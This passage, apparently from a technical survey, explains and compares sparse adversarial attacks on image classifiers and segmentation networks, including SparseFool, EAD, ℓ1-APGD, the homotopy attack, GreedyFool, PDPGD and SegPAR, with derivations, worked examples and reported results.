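An ImageNet image has d = 150,528 entries. With k = 50, if any 50 of the best m = 5,000 features are good enough, the bound is about 9,000 queries, whereas measuring every feature separately would take about 150,000. With m = 300, the bound rises to about 178,000 and the advantage disappears. Random search therefore needs more queries when fewer supports work. This is consistent with targeted attacks needing more queries, although the proof does not cover deep networks.

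### RFPAR and SegPAR: learning where to search

Sparse-RS draws its replacement pixels uniformly at random, without learning which regions are promising. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. In its Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement learning (RFPAR), a policy generates pixel positions and colours and receives a reward based on their effect on the model. The attack stores the best result so far. When the rewards stop improving, it resets the policy, keeps the stored changes and starts adding more.

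*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) extends RFPAR to semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The attacker sees only the predicted labels and may make 1,000 queries per image. Unlike RFPAR, SegPAR searches separately within the region of each predicted class, so that the queries do not all go to a few easy regions. It also measures progress against the model's original prediction instead of the previous step. If a step gives 10 pixels a new wrong label and returns 10 others to their original label, RFPAR's reward counts 20 changes, while SegPAR's counts a net gain of zero.

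The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages the results over the classes. A perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives the scores on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

| Network | No attack | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 0.798 | 0.176 | 0.101 |
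| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.057 |
| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.527 | 0.481 |

Both attacks used nearly all the queries they were allowed, between 919 and 993 on average. SegPAR changed 3.3% to 4.0% of the pixels and RFPAR about 4.5%. That is more than 30 times the 0.1% that Sparse-RS changed on ImageNet, but a segmentation attack has to alter many labels at once. The transformers SegFormer and SETR resisted both attacks better than the two convolutional networks did.

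The advantage of learning over random replacement is less clear. In the SegPAR experiments, a version of Sparse-RS adapted to the same task reached 0.172 on DeepLabV3 and 0.153 on PSPNet, almost the same as RFPAR, though it changed slightly more pixels. Adding only the new reward weakened RFPAR on Cityscapes, with scores of 0.210 and 0.171, so SegPAR's gain there depends on searching class by class.

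### What the searches gain and what they cost

Misleading gradients cannot affect a search that tests actual pixel changes. The advantage of such a search over gradient attacks was greatest on an MNIST network that Croce and Hein took from earlier work, trained to withstand dense ℓ∞ perturbations. With up to 15 changed pixels, SparseFool left the network's accuracy at 96.0% and a projected-gradient attack left it at 60.0%, but CornerSearch reduced it to zero. Tests with only the two gradient attacks would have made this network seem fairly robust. On an ordinary MNIST network, the projected-gradient attack was stronger than CornerSearch, leaving 3.6% accuracy compared with 9.2%.

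Sparse-RS had a similar advantage on ImageNet. With 50 pixels, it raised the error rate to 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50, while the best gradient attack reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Croce and colleagues attribute the gap to the discrete structure of the ℓ0 constraint. Too few steps probably don't explain it, since the gradient attack ran for 2,000.

Gradient-based attacks can still outperform gradient-free search when few perturbations work. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 limited to 150 entries rather than 150 pixels, a proximal attack with an ℓp penalty (p = 2/3) succeeded on 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS. The proximal attack took 10,000 steps, while Sparse-RS could use 100,000 queries. On segmentation, SegPAR often did better than the projected-gradient attack but did not quite match the newer Sparse-PGD. Song and colleagues note that neither gradient-based attack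 was designed for segmentation.

Search is the only practical way to attack some models. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run an optimisation for each prediction, so their gradients take too much computation to obtain. An earlier black-box attack that could change up to 12 pixels produced error rates of 31% and 23%. Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%, showing that both models were much less robust than the earlier attack suggested.

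The drawback of searching without gradients is the number of queries, which varies greatly. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues gave CornerSearch about 600,000 queries per image, and it still did worse than Sparse-RS with 10,000. Zhong and Liu object that both attacks usually need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, which makes them hard to use on large datasets. This is true of Sparse-RS in targeted attacks, but in untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks its median was 150 queries or fewer. The number of queries matters most in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images. For evaluation, where an attack runs only once per image, Zhong and Liu combine Sparse-RS with a gradient attack.

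## SparseFool: replacing the count with an ℓ1 norm

SparseFool avoids both JSMA's search over pairs of pixels and the thousands of queries that a gradient-free attack can need. Modas and colleagues replace the number of changed positions with the ℓ1 norm:

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

This problem is still hard for a deep network, but it becomes easy if the boundary between the two classes is flat. The attack is white-box and untargeted, but a small modification would make it target a chosen class.

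### The flat-boundary assumption

A network's decision boundary is the surface where its predicted class changes. Earlier studies found that this surface curves little near ordinary images, so Modas and colleagues approximate it there with a flat surface. A point on the flat surface and the direction perpendicular to it, called the normal, are enough to define it.

To find the point, SparseFool runs DeepFool, an older dense attack. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step in ℓ2 length to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It stops as soon as it crosses, so its final image x_B lies close to the real boundary. The normal w is the gradient at x_B of the new class's score minus the original class's score. Reaching the flat surface then requires

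w·δ = w·(x_B − x)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

### Solving the linear problem

The solver picks the entry with the largest absolute value in w and changes it by the amount needed to reach the surface without changing any other entry. If the entry hits its limit first, the solver leaves it there and moves on to the next largest.

Suppose w = (3, 2, 1), the inner product w·δ must reach 2.0, and each entry can change by at most 0.5. The first entry alone would need to change by 0.67, so it changes by the maximum of 0.5 and contributes 1.5. The second entry changes by 0.25 to contribute the remaining 0.5. The result is δ = (0.5, 0.25, 0), with an ℓ1 norm of 0.75. The change with the smallest ℓ2 norm is proportional to w, about (0.43, 0.29, 0.14), which alters all three entries and has an ℓ1 norm of 0.86.

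The limits on pixel values have a large effect. Modas and colleagues first tried DeepFool with ℓ1 steps and no limits. It fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. Many of the new values were outside the valid range, and clipping them to it cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping after every step did not help either.

Because the real boundary is curved, the solver's answer may not change the class. If it doesn't, SparseFool finds a new boundary point and normal from the altered image and solves again. It has no step for removing earlier changes that have become unnecessary. It can also aim beyond the boundary by multiplying the distance to x_B by a factor λ of at least 1. A larger λ needs fewer rounds but changes more pixels. In the example above, λ = 1.5 raises the required inner product to 3.0, which is reached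 only when all three entries are at their limits.

### Pixels, time and transfer

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA and a version of the one-pixel attack that adds pixels until it succeeds. They report the average time per image and the median share of pixels changed, which the table converts to a number of pixels.

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack, growing budget |
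|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to JSMA, which aimed at a random class while SparseFool moved towards the nearest one. The one-pixel attack ran on only 100 images, but its CIFAR-10 results still show that SparseFool's perturbations can be six or seven times larger than necessary. Modas and colleagues accept these larger perturbations in exchange for speed.

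On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool succeeded on all 4,000 images, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds. On VGG-16 it changed about 90 pixels, nearly five times as many as the version that ignored the valid range. Setting a similar number of random entries to black or white fooled the networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images.

The perturbations depend heavily on the network. Those computed for DenseNet-161 fooled VGG-16 on 28.2% of images, while those computed for VGG-16 fooled DenseNet-161 on only 8.2%. Modas and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones. However, the DenseNet-161 perturbations changed more pixels, which may account for part of the difference. The random changes fooled DenseNet-161 on 14.5% of images, more than the perturbations from VGG-16.

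Modas and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand dense ℓ∞ perturbations. The median number of perturbed pixels rose from 13 to 25, which they describe as a slight improvement in robustness. The increase may partly reflect SparseFool being less effective against networks trained this way, since it also did poorly on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network that CornerSearch defeated.

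### When a small ℓ1 norm means few changes

The ℓ1 norm limits the number of changed entries only if the individual changes are not too small. If each change has magnitude at least 0.3, an ℓ1 norm of 1.2 allows at most four changes.

A magnitude cap works in the opposite direction, because it sets a minimum on the count. If no entry can change by more than 8/255, a total change of 12 must involve at least 383 entries. In the solver's example, the first entry is enough with a cap of 0.7, but the attack needs two entries with a cap of 0.5 and all three with a cap of 0.35, at (0.35, 0.35, 0.25).

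Unequal limits on the features can make the ℓ1 solution less sparse than necessary even when the boundary is flat. In the earlier linear example, the score had to rise by 5.5, and three features contributed at rates of 8, 3 and 3 but could rise by at most 0.125, 1 and 1. The smallest ℓ1 change is (0.125, 1, 0.5), with a total of 1.625, whereas changing only the last two features takes a total of 1.83. Minimising the ℓ1 norm therefore changes three features when two would be enough, a weakness it shares with the saliency score.

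In SparseFool's own test of tighter caps on 100 ImageNet images, raising the cap above about 25/255 barely reduced the number of changed pixels. This may be because larger changes move the image away from the region where the boundary is flat, so the attack needs further rounds that change other pixels.

### Setting small changes to zero

The elastic-net attack, or EAD, charges for the ℓ1 norm instead of minimising it alone. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an ℓ1 term to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 objective:

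minimise c · max(0, largest non-target logit − target logit) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

EAD solves this with a proximal step. It takes a gradient step on the other terms, then reduces the size of every change by β and sets changes smaller than β to exactly zero. With β = 0.1, proposed changes of 0.35, −0.25 and 0.06 become 0.25, −0.15 and 0. A standard proximal step would reduce each change by β times the step size. EAD uses β itself, so at its initial step size of 0.01 the penalty acts as though β were 100 times larger.

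The ℓ1 penalty works better when the optimiser can set changes to exactly zero. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced EAD's average ℓ1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6. When Chen and colleagues instead used Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, which has no thresholding step, the norm fell only from 22.5 to 22.3. EAD's perturbations also became more concentrated, with the average largest change growing from 0.51 to 0.85.

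Chen and colleagues do not report how many pixels changed, but the norms they report give a rough minimum. The ratio ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², called the effective support, equals the count when all changes have the same size and is otherwise smaller. For the version of EAD that selects the smallest ℓ1 norm, the reported averages give about 41 entries on MNIST and 98 on CIFAR-10, compared with 130 and about 1,200 for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. EAD is therefore much sparser than the dense ℓ2 attack, but it still seems to need more changes than the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack, which changed 16 pixels on average on a similar MNIST network.

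EAD's perturbations also transferred better than those of the ℓ2 attack. With a larger required margin between the logits, EAD's perturbations for an ordinary MNIST network fooled a defensively distilled one in nearly 99% of attempts, compared with at most 88% for the ℓ2 attack.

### Spending an ℓ1 budget within the image limits

ℓ1-APGD fixes the ℓ1 norm as a budget and maximises the loss. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, designed it after finding that earlier projected-gradient attacks handled the valid range badly. Those attacks first returned to the ℓ1 budget and then clipped the pixel values, which wasted part of the budget.

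Suppose a gradient step proposes raising two entries by 0.6 and 0.3, the budget is 0.3, and the first entry can rise by only 0.1. Projecting onto the budget alone reduces both changes by 0.3 and gives (0.3, 0). Clipping then leaves (0.1, 0), which uses a third of the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.2), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein show how to compute this point exactly, with about the same amount of computation.

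The limits also determine how sparse the best step is. Without them, the best step under a linear approximation of the loss would put the whole budget on the entry with the largest gradient. An image entry can change by at most 1, so using a budget of 12 requires changing at least 12 entries. The best step takes entries in order of gradient size and changes each as far as its limit and the remaining budget allow, as SparseFool's solver does. If pixel values are uniformly random, each entry has room for an average change of 0.5, and Croce and Hein calculate that the step changes about 24.7 entries on average.

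Changing so few entries at a time would be slow, so ℓ1-APGD starts by updating a fifth of all entries and later reduces that number based on how many entries its best perturbation changes. It also starts with three times the allowed budget and reduces it in stages.

Croce and Hein tested ℓ1-APGD on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps and a budget of 12. It reduced accuracy more than every other white-box attack on 11 of them. On one network trained against ℓ2 perturbations, it reduced accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an earlier attack that updates a fixed share of entries, and 37.7% for EAD, which had nine times as many steps. The exception was a network whose defence obscures its gradients, where ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy to 41.4% and a black-box search reduced it to 20.2%.

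They also used ℓ1-APGD for adversarial training. The resulting network classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly and about 60% under the strongest ℓ1 attacks. This protection is narrow when measured in pixels. Four colour pixels have 12 entries, so a network that resists every perturbation within the budget also resists any change to four pixels. Moving twenty pixels to their furthest extreme colours, however, gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at least 30, well outside the budget.

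### The optimiser matters as well as the norm

If the norm alone determined sparsity, attacks would become steadily sparser as p fell towards 1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* for p from 1 to 2, on nine network architectures and four image datasets. For each p they chose the perturbation size that cut accuracy to a third of its original value, so that the attacks were equally effective. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and a Frank–Wolfe attack, which needs no projection, at higher values.

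The Gini index and the Hoyer measure, used alongside the ℓ0 count, are both 0 when every entry changes equally and close to 1 when a single entry accounts for the whole change. Unlike the count, they give little weight to tiny changes. Both had a peak near p = 1.3, and for adversarially trained networks this peak was their highest value.

The switch of algorithm explains part of this pattern. The Frank–Wolfe attack at p = 1.01 had a lower ℓ0 count than ℓ1-APGD on most models. On the other two measures, Duhme and colleagues call ℓ1-APGD less sparse in one passage and sparser in another, so only the ℓ0 count clearly ranks the two attacks.

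Rounding may contribute to the low count. For p above 1, the best linear step changes each entry in proportion to its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1), up to the entry's limit. At p = 1.01 this power is 100, so halving the gradient divides the change by about 10³⁰. A change that small is not zero, but it is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to a pixel value.

Neither algorithm guaranteed a sparse result. On vision transformers, attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels, and almost all of them when the model had been adversarially trained.

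### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack has to be

An ℓ1 attack might still depend on a few large changes to succeed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and lowering the magnitude cap in stages from 1 to 2/255. They attacked six ordinary networks with ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which looks for the smallest ℓ1 norm. The main budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 on ImageNet.

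In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest such cap, the median combination kept 97% of its success, while the largest change fell by 80% and the effective support grew by 177%.

These perturbations differed in more than size. For each successful capped perturbation from ℓ1-APGD, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. The table gives the medians.

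| Network and cap | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |

Perturbations with the same ℓ1 norm can therefore have effective supports that differ by a factor of eight, and both usually fool the network. The attack has to account for the cap while it runs. On CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD succeeded 46.7% of the time when its finished perturbations were clipped to 16/255, and about 92% of the time when it optimised within the cap. FMN succeeded only 3.8% of the time after clipping.

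The percentages are relative to each attack's own uncapped result, which may fall short of the best possible. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some successful perturbations.

Networks trained to withstand dense ℓ∞ perturbations behaved differently. On two such transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success rate at every cap tested. This is expected because their training targets small changes to every entry, so large changes to fewer entries are more effective against them. SLIDE tolerated a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet network, but even without a cap it succeeded on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for ℓ1-APGD.

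## The homotopy attack: penalising the count itself

SparseFool and EAD replace the count of changed entries with the ℓ1 norm, which can favour a perturbation with more changes than necessary. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, keep the count itself as the penalty:

minimise J(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The loss J falls as the model's output moves towards the target class or, in an untargeted attack, as the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks. The attack is white-box and caps the magnitude of the perturbation at ε, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.05, or about 13 of 255 grey levels. Together, the two constraints limit each entry to a single range.

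### Deriving the proximal step

The count has no useful slope, so the attack uses the proximal gradient method, which takes the gradient of the loss alone and then deals with the penalty exactly. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and let g be the gradient at the current perturbation δᵏ. The loss then never exceeds

J(x + δᵏ) + g·(δ − δᵏ) + (L/2)‖δ − δᵏ‖²

Completing the square turns this bound into (L/2)‖δ − s‖² plus a constant, where s = δᵏ − g/L is the result of an ordinary gradient step. The next perturbation is the one that minimises

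(L/2)‖δ − s‖² + λ‖δ‖₀

within the allowed range. This problem splits into a separate one for each entry, with only two candidates to compare. Setting the entry to zero costs (L/2)s². Any nonzero value costs λ plus a term that grows with its distance from s, so the best nonzero value is P(s), the allowed value closest to s. It costs λ + (L/2)(P(s) − s)². The entry should therefore take the value P(s) if

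s² − (P(s) − s)² > 2λ/L

and zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding with box limits, and Zhu and colleagues credit the rule to Lu (2012), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for l₀ Regularized Convex Cone Programming*.

With L = 1, λ = 0.001 and a cap of 0.05, the left side must exceed 0.002. If s = 0.06, then P(s) = 0.05 and the left side is 0.0036 − 0.0001 = 0.0035, so the entry becomes 0.05. If s = 0.04, which is within the range, the left side is only 0.0016, so the entry becomes 0. EAD's proximal step shrinks every surviving change, whereas this one keeps a surviving change at its full size unless it exceeds the allowed range.

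The rule also accounts for how far an entry can move. An entry at 0.99 with s = 0.06 can rise by only 0.01. The left side is then 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011, so the entry stays unchanged. An attack that thresholded s before clipping would keep this nearly useless change.

This can solve the linear example in which both greedy addition and the ℓ1 norm changed three features instead of two. The features contributed at rates of 8, 3 and 3, and could rise by at most 0.125, 1 and 1. From a zero perturbation with L = 1, the left sides are 1.98, 5 and 5, so any λ between 1 and 2.5 selects only the last two features, which are enough. But the result depends on the step size. With L = 10, the first feature has the largest left side, so the first step would favour it.

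Zhu and colleagues extend the rule to groups of entries by summing its left side over each group. Suppose the three channels of a pixel have s = 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, all within the range. None passes the 0.002 test alone, but their squares total 0.0026, so the group rule keeps the whole pixel. In a CIFAR-10 test with larger groups, targeted attacks changed on average 5.5 of the 80 groups but 502 entries, about three times as many entries as when the penalty counted entries individually.

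### Why a fixed λ is hard to choose

If λ is too large, the first step from a zero perturbation returns zero. The gradient is then unchanged, so repeating the step at the same size never changes the image. If λ is too small, many entries pass the test at once.

The range between these extremes can be narrow. Suppose L = 1 and a gradient step gives four entries the values 0.046, 0.045, 0.044 and 0.043. Setting λ = 0.00106 makes all four zero, while λ = 0.00092, only 13% lower, keeps them all. An image has thousands of entries, and the right λ also depends on the image, the target class and the scale of the loss. Attacks with a fixed weight, such as SAPF, which learns a mask of positions, may therefore need several complete runs to find a suitable value.

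### Lowering λ in stages

The homotopy attack instead starts with a large λ and lowers it in stages, using the result of each stage as the starting point for the next. This technique, called continuation or homotopy, comes from convex sparse optimisation.

The attack finds the starting value of λ by raising it in equal steps until one iteration from a zero perturbation leaves the image unchanged. It then lowers λ in smaller steps until an iteration changes at least one entry, and multiplies that value by a constant chosen to favour sparsity.

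Each stage runs up to a fixed number of proximal steps. The solver, nmAPG, speeds up the search by extrapolating from the last two perturbations, and corrects the extrapolation if it turns out badly. Since L is unknown for a neural network, the solver finds a step size by trial. If the image isn't in the target class at the end of the stage, the attack lowers λ and continues.

Even when λ is lowered gradually, the count can jump, because the loss is not convex and many entries can pass the threshold together. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit how many nonzero entries each stage can add. If a stage starts with 40 nonzero entries and the limit is 10, the attack keeps only the 50 largest after every proximal step and sets the rest to zero.

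The attack can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, where it adds entries without making full use of those it already has. To detect this, it checks whether the average size of the nonzero changes is below a fixed fraction of the cap (for example, below 0.04 if the fraction is 0.8 and the cap is 0.05). If so, it temporarily allows only a few new entries per stage and runs gradient descent on the existing entries with nearly all the weight on the loss. Zhu and colleagues call this gradient descent a post-attack perturbation, although it runs only before the attack succeeds.

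The attack stops at the first stage that produces the target class. It does not then remove redundant entries, so some of the last ones added may be unnecessary.

### GreedyFool: adding pixels and then removing them

The main competing method in the experiments was *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which combines the greedy strategies of JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. It adds pixels until the attack succeeds, then removes as many as it can.

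In the adding stage, GreedyFool computes the gradient at the current image, selects the unused pixels with the largest gradients, and updates all the selected pixels together. Unlike JSMA, it can therefore keep adjusting a pixel after choosing it. A second neural network estimates how visible a change would be at each position. GreedyFool excludes the 30% of positions where changes would be most visible and gives some of the others less weight.

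In the removal stage, GreedyFool restores the pixel with the smallest change and tries different overall sizes for the remaining perturbation. If none works, it marks that pixel as necessary and moves on to the next. Without the visibility map, and with a cap of 10/255, this stage reduced the average number of changed pixels on ImageNet from 537 to 427. Adding the map raised the average to 552, so GreedyFool gives up some sparsity to make its changes harder to see.

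### Entry counts under a cap of 0.05

Zhu and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. The targeted tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with nine target classes per image. Both attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the average number of changed entries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
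|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 72 | 2,706 | 387 |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 116 | 10,837 | 1,128 |

In targeted attacks, the homotopy attack changed 43% fewer entries than GreedyFool on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet. Even for the hardest target class of each CIFAR-10 image, it changed 234 entries on average, fewer than GreedyFool's average over all targets. The gap was larger on a ResNet-18, a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, where the homotopy attack averaged 248 entries in targeted attacks and GreedyFool averaged 668.

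Counting entries favours the homotopy attack, however, because GreedyFool selects whole pixels. Its algorithm uses one mask value per pixel, although Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as treating each channel separately. GreedyFool's 289 entries on CIFAR-10 could therefore lie in as few as 96 pixels, and the homotopy attack's 165 could lie in anywhere from 55 to 165, so these averages do not show which attack changed fewer pixels. In the targeted attacks on ImageNet, the homotopy attack did change fewer, averaging at most 2,706 pixels against at least 3,612 for GreedyFool.

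GreedyFool's settings may also have increased its count. To save time when the cap is below 128/255, it adds one pixel in the first round, two in the second, and so on. Zhu and colleagues used the original implementation, which would have added more pixels if it included the visibility map. In the test with a cap of 10/255, removing the map cut the average count by 23%, which is too little to explain the gap on ImageNet.

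The homotopy attack takes considerably longer to achieve its advantage. A targeted attack took 22.64 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.43 for GreedyFool, and 517 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 71. The homotopy attack was still three to four times as fast as SAPF.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Zhu and colleagues also ran two simpler versions in targeted attacks. One used nmAPG with a binary search for λ, and the other lowered λ in stages without the limit on new entries or the extra gradient descent.

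| Version | CIFAR-10 entries | ImageNet entries |
|---|---|---|
| nmAPG with a binary search for λ | 283 | 13,582 |
| Lowering λ in stages only | 223 | 16,343 |
| Full homotopy attack | 168 | 2,889 |

Lowering λ in stages helped on CIFAR-10 but made the result worse on ImageNet. Adding the two controls then cut the number of changed entries on ImageNet by 82%. Without them, the attack changed more entries than GreedyFool did in the main experiment, whether or not λ was lowered in stages. Most of the homotopy attack's advantage on large images therefore comes from these controls, rather than from penalising the exact count or lowering λ in stages alone. Zhu and colleagues added both controls at once, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

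### Why uncapped attacks report much smaller counts

The homotopy attack changes 72 entries on CIFAR-10, while CornerSearch changes a median of two pixels. CornerSearch can turn a black pixel white, but the homotopy attack can change each entry by only 0.05, so it needs many more entries to make the same total change.

Dong and colleagues varied the cap in their untargeted tests of GreedyFool while keeping the attack and the network the same, so the results show how much the cap matters. The table gives the median number of changed pixels.

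| Cap | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 255/255 (no effective cap) | 4 | 27 |
| 100/255 | 8 | 41 |
| 10/255 | 34 | 222.5 |

Tightening the cap to 10/255 increased both medians more than eightfold. A count under a cap of 0.05 therefore cannot be compared directly with an uncapped one, even if both attacks count pixels.

The homotopy attack changes entries, on average, by nearly as much as the cap allows. Its targeted CIFAR-10 perturbations had an average ℓ1 norm of 7.96 spread over 165 entries, or about 0.048 per entry. SAPF's perturbations had a slightly smaller ℓ1 norm, 7.49, but changed 518 entries.

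### What convergence to a critical point guarantees

Lu proves that iterative hard thresholding converges to a local minimiser when the loss is convex and the variables have box limits. A neural network's loss is not convex, so Zhu and colleagues rely on a 2015 result by Li and Lin, which shows that under certain conditions nmAPG converges to a critical point, where the first-order conditions for a minimum hold.

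With the ℓ0 count, these conditions are easy to meet. Changing a zero entry by any amount adds λ to the objective, while a small enough change reduces the loss by less than λ. Zero entries therefore always satisfy the conditions. For nonzero entries, the conditions require only that no small allowed adjustment would reduce the loss to first order. One can choose almost any support, adjust its values until the loss stops falling, and obtain a critical point. The unaltered image is a local minimum, and therefore a critical point, for every positive λ.

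Convergence therefore does not guarantee that the attack succeeds or that it changes the fewest possible entries. In the earlier hidden-unit example, the gradient is zero at the start, so every proximal step returns the original image however small λ is, even though changing two inputs would succeed.

The guarantee also does not cover the whole homotopy attack. It applies to nmAPG with a fixed λ and a loss whose gradient varies smoothly, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. After each proximal step, the attack removes entries beyond its limit, which is not part of nmAPG. The evidence that the attack finds sparse perturbations comes from the experiments.

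### Other proximal attacks on the count

ProxLogBarrier works in the opposite direction, starting with a misclassified noisy image and moving it towards the original. *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) adds a logarithmic term that grows without bound as the image approaches the decision boundary. After each proximal step, the attack checks whether the image is still misclassified. If it isn't, the attack moves it back towards the previous image. The convergence theorem the paper cites assumes a convex penalty, so it does not apply to the ℓ0 version.

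On MNIST, ProxLogBarrier changed a median of 6 pixels, compared with 11 for SparseFool and 25 for JSMA. On ImageNet, Pooladian and colleagues found the ℓ0 step "far too strict" and used the ℓ1 norm instead. The reason may be the threshold, which is about 1.41 under their reported settings. No entry can differ from its original value by more than 1, so a change can survive only if the gradient step pushes it well outside the valid range before clipping.

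The Gradual Sparse Attack (GSA) also starts with a dense perturbation. According to Heshmati and colleagues, it makes the perturbation sparser in stages, using proximal steps for the ℓ0 count, the ℓ1 norm or the SCAD penalty.

PDPGD (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) adjusts the penalty in both directions during a single run. It gives more weight to the loss while the model still classifies the image correctly, and more to sparsity once the image is misclassified. This lets it keep searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success, whereas the homotopy attack stops there.

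PDPGD applies its threshold before clipping to the valid range, so it can keep changes that clipping then mostly removes. It counts pixels, but keeps a pixel only if its largest channel passes the threshold. The exact proximal step for the pixel count instead uses the sum of the squared channels, as in the group rule that Zhu and colleagues derive. In the earlier example with channel values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, PDPGD would discard the pixel, although the exact rule keeps it.

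Despite these approximations, PDPGD performed well without a magnitude cap. The table shows the average number of pixels changed when attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It also shows the time for 1,000 images, averaged over that network and two adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | Average pixels | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD, 100 restarts | 2.86 | 11,620 s |
| PDPGD, 10 restarts | 3.16 | 1,316 s |
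| CornerSearch | 3.98 | 23,603 s |
| SparseFool | 17.73 | 790 s |
| JSMA | 21.29 | 1,333 s |

With 10 restarts, PDPGD changed fewer pixels than CornerSearch in about one eighteenth of the time. CornerSearch remained competitive on an MNIST network trained to withstand dense ℓ∞ perturbations, where it changed 3.85 pixels on average, while PDPGD changed 4.27 with 10 restarts and 3.82 with 100. Matyasko and Chau also tried replacing the count with ℓp penalties for p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, whose proximal steps also have exact formulas.

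## The non-Lipschitz attack: an ℓp penalty with a shrinking support

The non-Lipschitz attack, or NLA, uses the ℓp penalty, which lies between the exact count in the homotopy attack and the ℓ1 norm in SparseFool and EAD. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Lipschitz Attack*, add this penalty to the attack's loss. With J as a loss that falls as the model moves towards a wrong class, the problem is:

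minimise J(x + δ) + λ · (sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty itself was not new to sparse attacks, since Matyasko and Chau had already tried it in PDPGD. Lin and colleagues' abstract lists what they add: a lower bound on the size of the nonzero changes, an algorithm that shrinks the support and thresholds small entries, and an inner solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each of these has a counterpart in earlier work on ℓp optimisation. The derivations and examples below follow that earlier work, and NLA may differ from them in its details.

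### Why the slope at zero is infinite

Like the half-power penalty, |t|ᵖ has an unbounded slope near zero for every p between 0 and 1, because its slope at positive t is p·t^(p − 1) and the exponent p − 1 is negative. With p = 1/2, a change of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.1, which is 10 times its size, and a change of 0.0001 has a penalty of 0.01, which is 100 times its size. A function is Lipschitz if some constant limits how much its value can change per unit change in input. The absolute value |t| is Lipschitz with constant 1, but |t|ᵖ is not Lipschitz because its slope has no upper limit.

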